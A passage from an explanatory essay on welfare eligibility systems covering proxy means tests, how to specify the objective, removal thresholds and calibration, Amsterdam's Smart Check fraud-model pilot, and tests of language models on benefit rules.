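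The earlier worked example for proxy means tests illustrates why. It assumes that 20% of people are poor and that the formula explains 53% of the variation in consumption. The table shows the share of poor people who get the benefit.

| Places, as a share of the population | Same formula | Perfect selection | Same formula, twice the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| 20% | 59% | 100% | 84% |

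When a program has places for only 5% of the population, about four in five recipients are poor, so even perfect selection would correct few mistakes. Perfect selection would do better than doubling the places if the program covered 20%. But real improvements in prediction are much smaller. Nearly doubling the number of traits in the African formulas reduced the error by only about five percentage points. Adding places costs much more than improving prediction, because each new place requires a full benefit every year.

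An agency could also choose whole areas or institutions instead of scoring individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which individual selection does better only if inequality between areas or institutions is low and the budget is high. When need is concentrated in a few places, choosing those places reaches most of the people in need. Evidence from eviction prevention, however, favors individual targeting. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) found that it reached substantially more at-risk households than untargeted outreach, even after allowing for costs, and that it still helped where segregation was high.

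### Why the advice for Ethiopia depends on the definition of success

Unai Fischer-Abaigar and his co-authors simulated an Ethiopian cash programme in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. They trained a formula with 54 traits on three-quarters of the households and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. A survey visit cost $13 and a payment was $100, both adjusted for local prices. The programme began with data on 20% of households and places for 5%. Households without data got an average score, so their scores did not show whether they were poor.

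"Better data" here means visiting more households with the same questionnaire. The researchers judged the results in two ways. The first counts the poor households reached:

value of a payment = 1 if the household is below the poverty line, and 0 if it isn't

Grosh and colleagues object to measures like this because they treat a mix-up between the 19th and 21st percentiles as seriously as one between the 5th and the 60th. The second measure avoids that problem by valuing each payment according to how poor the household is. If w is the household's yearly consumption and b is the payment, then:

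value of a payment = ½ × [1 ÷ w² − 1 ÷ (w + b)²]

Hanna and Olken used this formula, which economists call constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), with the same weight on poorer households. Suppose the poverty line is $1,000 and the payment is $100. The last column sets the value of paying household B at 1.

| Household | Yearly consumption | Value, counting poor households | Value, giving more weight to the poorest |
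|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 1 | 5.2 |
| B | $900 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | $1,100 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | $2,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agency that picks one of these households at random achieves, on average, half the best possible result on the first measure but only a third on the second. Information is therefore worth more under the second measure. Extra places are worth less under it, because once the agency has paid A, also paying B doubles the total on the first measure but adds only about a fifth on the second.

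In the Ethiopian simulation, that difference changed the recommended split between data and places. When the researchers counted poor households, a small increase in places helped much more than a small increase in data, but each place cost about eight times as much as a survey visit. The two effects cancelled out, so the programme's starting mix was already about right, and data and places should grow together as the budget rises. When the researchers gave more weight to the poorest, the programme had too little data and could do more good at the same cost by surveying more households and paying fewer. In that case, much of any initial budget should go on surveys.

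It would be hard to persuade an agency to follow that second recommendation. Ethiopia had about 27.3 million households, so paying 5% of them would cost about $137 million a year, while surveying the 80% without data would cost about $284 million. An agency could spread the survey cost over several years, an option the simulation leaves out, but the scores would become less accurate in the meantime.

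The researchers also let the size of the payment vary, while holding data collection fixed at 20% of households and using the second measure. With a small budget, the best design made larger payments to fewer households. Above a certain budget, it switched abruptly to smaller payments for many more. The abrupt switch disappeared when data collection could vary too, so it is not a general rule.

The best option was different again in the researchers' other example, German jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Most of the benefit from prediction came from data on people's past dealings with the employment agency. Once the agency had added that data, it would do better to help more people than to collect more data, under the costs the researchers assumed.

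### The facts that decide the matter in a given country

The poverty rate matters most for comparing the money that reaches the poor. If 20% of people are poor, they receive 20% of a universal budget. In the African surveys, selecting the 20% of people with the lowest scores sent 49% of the budget to the poor. A universal programme would therefore need about 2.5 times the budget to give the poor the same total. If 40% of people are poor, selection sends them 68%, and a universal programme needs only 1.7 times as much.

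The budget per person determines whether a universal payment would be large enough to help. In the African simulations, the payment was worth about 5% of the poverty line, which would do little for someone living at half the line. A government that can afford only this much will usually do more for the poorest by paying fewer people, provided that its data are recent and its cut-off admits enough people to fill the programme's places. If its registry is ten years old, a child benefit may be better. A country that can afford to cover all its poor has less need to remove ineligible recipients and more reason to find out why eligible people are missing.

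A country that taxes most incomes can reduce the cost of giving everyone $100 by recovering the money from richer people through taxes. But Hanna and Olken report that 87.5% of workers in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earned too little to pay income tax, so those governments would have to rely on taxes on spending, which also fall on the poor.

Political support is the hardest of these facts to measure. Voters may pay more for a programme that benefits them too. In *How Narrowly Should Anti-poverty Programs Be Targeted?* (Klasen and Lange, 2016), the results of simulations for Bolivia and Indonesia depended on how the budget responded to the share of people covered. In the country with 20% poverty, a universal benefit that tripled the budget would give the poor more in total than selection does, and its rules would exclude none of them. If it raised the budget by only half, the poor would get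 less than they do under selection.

The policy people prefer now may not be the best one for later generations. Ferreira, Peruffo and Valério (2025), in *Cash transfer policies in developing countries*, modelled Brazil and found that the current generation would favour a basic income, although a means-tested payment that required children to attend school reduced poverty more in the long run. That advantage came through education, so the school requirement may explain it more than the means test does. A universal child benefit could have the same requirement, but it would then exclude children who had dropped out of school.

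## How should the objective of an eligibility system be specified?

Even a benefit for all children or all pensioners needs a rule for who qualifies, and most programmes test for much more than age. Somebody has to choose what the test measures, how much each kind of mistake counts, who gets how much, and what happens when the records are inconclusive. An agency that never discusses these choices still makes them, for instance by accepting the equal weights built into ordinary regression.

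### Choosing what to predict

The standard example of a badly chosen target variable is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted what patients would cost, not how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less than equally ill white patients and received lower scores. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

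Ordinary accuracy checks would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check, since it is easy to measure and reliable.

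The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target variable that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

The 2025 work on racial bias in health data compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as prediction targets, and identified the least biased using only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when the target is a proxy, adding a trait to the model can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the real outcome worse. For example, if fraud is equally common everywhere but inspectors have mostly visited one district, the district will predict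 recorded fraud, and a model that leaves it out will be better at finding actual fraud.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a model is predicting the wrong thing. The developer names an outcome the model should predict and one it shouldn't, and the model passes only if its errors are clearly smaller for the first. One of the paper's examples is the UK's welfare department, which used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud, although many inaccuracies are honest mistakes. The test could check whether a risk score predicts confirmed fraud better than it predicts honest mistakes.

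Passing the test is only as informative as the comparison it uses, though. The health algorithm would probably have passed a test that compared cost with race, because it was predicting cost. Failing is inconclusive too, since a valid model can fail the test.

The natural starting point for a welfare benefit is its statute. An agency could have experienced officials decide a few hundred applicants' cases using all the evidence the law makes relevant, including an interview. It could then measure how often each candidate target, such as bank deposits or estimated consumption, contradicts those decisions, and for which groups. Past decisions are a poor substitute for these new ones because they contain mistakes, as in the Dutch childcare scandal.

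Without such a comparison, the proxy can gradually replace the legal definition. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, who studied Peru's household targeting system, argue that such systems can change how a government decides who deserves support, according to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*.

### The poorest people and those who would gain most

The poorest households may not be the ones that money helps most, so a government could measure poverty perfectly and still not know whom to pay. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examined this trade-off using an experiment in western Kenya, in which GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages.

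A 2022 working paper used 16 household traits to predict how poor each of 4,749 households would be without a cash payment and how much the payment would help it. It divided the households in half twice, once by predicted poverty and once by predicted gain. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most, but the payment raised household consumption by 64% more in the latter. Larger households gained more, while households headed by young or old people were more likely to be among the poorest.

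The best choice depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people become better off. Suppose a planner can pay half of the households. A planner who values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $49 would pay 54% of the poorest half and 68% of the half that gains most. A planner who values the same gamble at $41, and so cares much more about the poorest, would pay 91% of the poorest half and 35% of the half that gains most. The 2022 draft concluded that selecting only on poverty is generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner. The published version makes an exception for planners whose preferences are "extremely redistributive".

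Choosing recipients by how much they would gain is useful to a charity deciding who should get a single large payment, but much less useful to an office administering a legal right. If the law entitles destitute people to food, a destitute widow doesn't lose her claim because a family of seven would benefit more. Few agencies could copy the method, since estimating who gains requires an experiment in which some households receive no payment.

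### How sure should an agency be before it removes someone?

Suppose an agency has evidence, but not proof, that someone on a benefit is ineligible. Let p be the probability that the person is ineligible, C_E the loss from removing an eligible person, and C_I the loss from paying an ineligible one.

expected cost of removing the person = (1 − p) × C_E

expected cost of continuing to pay = p × C_I

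Removal has the lower expected cost when p × C_I is greater than (1 − p) × C_E, which rearranges to:

p > C_E ÷ (C_E + C_I)

If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should remove someone only when the chance that they are ineligible is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. Suppose 1,000 people each have an 85% chance of being ineligible. Removing them all would wrongly exclude about 150 eligible people, while paying them all would mean about 850 wrongful payments. If each wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, removing them does 1,350 units of harm and paying them does 850, so the agency should keep paying even though most of them don't qualify.

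An agency that removes people when their estimated probability of being ineligible exceeds a threshold t is acting as if a wrongful removal were t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a wrongful payment. At a threshold of 50%, it treats the two errors as equally bad, and at 60% it treats a wrongful removal as one and a half times as bad. Officials may be applying these ratios without knowing it, even if they would never defend them in public.

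How much weight to give wrongful exclusion relative to wrongful payment is a political judgement, so ministers or legislators should decide it openly, after hearing from people who depend on the benefit. A contractor paid to find savings is badly placed to judge the harm of leaving someone hungry. The weights should also differ between benefits. Losing health cover in the middle of treatment does more damage than losing a small heating supplement, so stopping health cover should require stronger evidence that the person is ineligible.

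Passing the threshold doesn't by itself make a removal lawful, because most welfare statutes require a decision about whether the particular person qualifies, not whether most people with a similar record do.

This rule suits a benefit that every eligible person is entitled to receive. If a programme has a fixed number of places and a waiting list, removing one person admits another, so the agency should compare the two people's chances of being eligible.

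### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the people given a 90% chance of being ineligible, about 90% are. Many scores that look like percentages aren't probabilities. A name-matching program may rate two records as 95% similar, but the chance that they belong to the same person also depends on how common the name is.

Whether a match justifies removing someone also depends on how many people on the list are ineligible. In the earlier Indian example, where 7% of households were ineligible and the software falsely matched 2% of the others, a flagged household had only a 79% chance of being ineligible. That is below the 90% threshold, so the agency should not remove anyone based on a match alone. The false-match rate would have to be below about 0.84% to justify doing so.

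Overconfident scores can lead an agency to remove people when continuing to pay them would do less harm. Suppose the agency counts removing an eligible person as 9 units of harm and paying an ineligible person as 1, so it removes anyone whose chance of being ineligible is above 90%. If a model gives 1,000 people a 95% chance of being ineligible and the true figure is 70%, the agency will remove them all. That excludes 300 eligible people and causes 2,700 units of harm, compared with 700 for continuing to pay everyone.

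To check calibration, an agency has to investigate a random sample of people at each level of the score, including people it would not otherwise have investigated. With 400 cases, it could estimate a rate near 90% to within about three percentage points. It should also check groups separately, because scores that are right on average can be badly wrong for people with common surnames or irregular work. It should repeat the check over time, because each round of removals changes who is left on the list.

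### Who gets paid, and how much

Most programmes turn a prediction into a payment by treating it as exact. Yamin asks what they should do when they know that it isn't. He scores each payment by the squared distance between the poverty line and what the household has afterwards:

loss = (poverty line − consumption − payment)²

Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. If the agency knew everyone's consumption, it would do best to raise the poorest household to the level of the next poorest, then raise both together, and continue until the money ran out. The usual rule approximates this using predictions. The agency subtracts the same amount from each household's predicted shortfall, so that the total fits the budget, and pays what remains.

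That rule is weak because the largest predicted shortfalls are often partly due to prediction error. Yamin proves that, if incomes lie within some fixed range, another rule using the same predictions and budget would never do worse on average and would sometimes do better. The rule he proposes moves each predicted shortfall towards what is plausible given the spread of incomes in the population, and moves imprecise predictions the most.

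A simplified example shows how this changes who is paid. Suppose households are normally distributed around an average of $200 above the poverty line, with a standard deviation of $300. The agency has $300 to divide among three of them.

| Household | Predicted shortfall | Standard error of prediction | Usual payment | Adjusted shortfall | Payment after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $100 | $150 | $340 | $217.50 |
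| B | $400 | $300 | $150 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $250 | $100 | $0 | $205 | $82.50 |

A and B look equally poor, but the estimate for B is much less reliable, so B loses its payment to A and C.

In Yamin's simulations for nine African countries, the adjusted rule paid 6.6% of people, compared with 3.6% under the usual rule, but its larger payments were about half the size of the usual rule's. It reached 19.6% of people living on less than half the poverty line, rather than 12.1%. The usual rule lifted more people over the poverty line because its payments were bigger, so a minister judged by the poverty rate might prefer it.

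The adjustment puts households with unusual combinations of traits at a disadvantage that does not show up in the averages. Predictions for these households are the least precise because the survey contains few others like them. If two households have the same low prediction, the unusual one gets less than the other, or nothing. An agency that adopted the rule would need to collect better evidence about unusual households to avoid excluding people because they are hard to classify.

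The loss formula also treats ending up $100 above the line as being as bad as ending up $100 below it. A household with a 30% chance of being $400 short and a 70% chance of being $200 above the line is $20 above it on average, so a rule that penalises overpayment gives it nothing, even if there is money left over. A rule that counts only remaining poverty would pay it something, because a payment might help and its only downside is using up the budget.

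This difference mattered in Ethiopia, where the predictions were weakest. The adjusted rule left about a third of the Ethiopian budget unspent, and all the rules scored worse than paying nobody. When Yamin counted only remaining poverty, his rule used the whole budget. In seven of the nine countries, the choice made almost no difference because the budgets were so small that both rules used all the money.

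Yamin penalises overpayment because it can cause social harm. He cites an Indonesian study in which payments to ineligible households were associated with more crime and less participation in community groups, while missing eligible households was not associated with either. This is a reason for some penalty, but not for one equal to the penalty for underpayment. The budget already accounts for the wasted money, so unless a programme meant to relieve poverty has local evidence of such harm, its objective should count only the poverty that remains.

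Many programmes pay every recipient the same amount and can adjust only the cut-off. They can rearrange the removal formula to find the minimum probability of being poor at which to accept a household. The one-in-five threshold in quantile regression comes from this calculation.

### When records conflict or are missing

An agency with contradictory data can refuse, pay or investigate. Suppose again that a wrongful removal counts as a loss of nine units and a wrongful payment as a loss of one, and that an investigation counts as a loss of 0.2 units and is always accurate.

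| Chance that the person is ineligible | Cost of refusing | Cost of paying | Cost of investigating | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Pay |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Investigate |
| 85% | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.20 | Investigate |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Refuse |

Investigating has the lowest expected loss when the chance of ineligibility is between 20% and about 98%, so refusing without a check makes sense only when the evidence is almost conclusive. These figures assume that payments continue during the investigation. If payments stop first, the loss from investigating has to include the several weeks that each eligible person spends without money for food or rent.

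Before treating a missing record or an unanswered letter as evidence of ineligibility, the agency should find out how often the people concerned are actually ineligible. For example, it could trace 200 people who didn't reply to a letter. If 120 of them were eligible, someone who didn't reply would have a 40% chance of being ineligible, and the right default would be to phone or visit them.

The objective should also account for how unpleasant investigations can be. Amsterdam's welfare officials can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. More than half of the city's investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city's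 attempt to reduce that share is the best-documented trial of a welfare fraud model.

### Amsterdam's trial of a fraud model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would choose which new welfare applications to investigate, a job caseworkers had been doing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the serious errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

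The designers took unusual care. They chose a type of model that people can inspect and gave it 15 traits, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. When tested in May 2022, the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

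The team then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data. This equalised the rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city reported equivalent treatment on almost all the sensitive characteristics it had analysed.

In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the cases that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, this time against Dutch applicants and women. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, which the city hadn't checked. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said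 he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

Some of the reversal could have been chance. If the model's underlying rate of wrong flags were 10% in each of two groups of 800 people, a measured gap of up to three percentage points between them would not be surprising. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But the model had not outperformed caseworkers, which removed the main reason for using it, whether or not it was biased.

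Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the decision returned the city to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, also objected, asking why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. A fair answer is that the model had to be worth its extra cost, which the city estimated at roughly €535,000. That doesn't excuse failing to address the caseworkers' bias, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

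### What a trial should be able to find

Amsterdam's experience is a strong argument for testing on live applications, because results from old cases had looked good. A safer test would hide the scores from everyone who handles the applications, so that a faulty model would harm nobody. The agency would still have to investigate a random sample of both flagged and unflagged applications, because otherwise it would know only where the model and the caseworkers disagreed, not which was right.

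When a system refuses or removes people, the best evidence still comes from rechecking a random sample of those people, as with appeals. The interviewers should be paid by someone other than the agency, and they should apply the legal rule afresh without knowing why each person was refused.

The agency should decide before the trial which results would end it. Suppose it is willing to accept that 10% of removals are wrong. If 10% were wrong, a survey of 400 removed people would find about 40 who were eligible, and would be unlikely to find more than 52. If it found more than 52, the agency could stop removals and recheck everyone already affected. Publishing this threshold makes it harder for managers who have spent years on a system to ask to extend the trial by a year.

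### Testing language models on benefit rules

An agency could ask a language model whether an applicant qualifies, or use it to translate regulations into ordinary computer code that determines eligibility. Both uses avoid the need for a proxy for poverty, but they depend on the model interpreting the regulations correctly.

In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University published tests of chatbots' answers about eligibility for American food stamps and Medicaid, and of code that AI models wrote for these programs. Some of the answers were wrong, and people needed to check the code before relying on it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to how often current ones make mistakes.

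Generating code is still the safer of the two uses, because experts can read the code, run it on thousands of invented households and correct it once for everybody, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. The invented households should include awkward cases such as a lodger who shares meals or wages that arrive late, because a model can score well on routine applications and still fail the people most at risk of exclusion. A good test would also report wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals.

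Even code without bugs can only apply a rule to the facts it receives, so it would repeat the mistake about the funeral collection unless somebody asked what the money was for.

### The case against predicting individuals

Some critics think that specifying the objective better would not be enough to fix these systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan) argues that the same faults recur wherever institutions use machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. The prediction target doesn't match the real goal, people's lives are hard to predict, and those affected can't effectively contest the decision. Because these faults are so common, the paper says developers should have to show that a particular system avoids them before anyone uses it.

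The objection that lives are unpredictable applies only in part to eligibility systems. It has less force against proxy means tests, which estimate what a household consumes now, or database matches, which check whether someone owns a car today, because neither forecasts the future. But the case against prediction is stronger here in another respect. An official could usually establish whether a person qualifies by looking at their circumstances. When an agency uses a statistical guess instead, it avoids that work, and the applicant bears the risk of error.

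Defenders of formulas can argue that a programme with too few places must choose among applicants, and that a formula finds far more of the poor than a lottery does. Evidence from other services on the value of individual targeting is mixed. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites research on Wisconsin schools, where early warning systems could deliver much of their value without predicting any individual pupil's risk, but also the eviction-prevention study, in which individual targeting clearly worked better. The argument for formulas is convincing for scarce, discretionary help, but it doesn't justify taking away a benefit that a person is legally entitled to, because an entitlement programme doesn't have to leave out anyone who is eligible.

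Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, called the city's experiment with a fraud-detection algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

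A model for that purpose could be inaccurate and still do good, because its usual mistake would be an unnecessary letter. Suppose a letter costs $2 and one in twenty eligible recipients then claims a benefit worth $2,000 to them. It would be worth writing to anyone with more than a 2% chance of being eligible.
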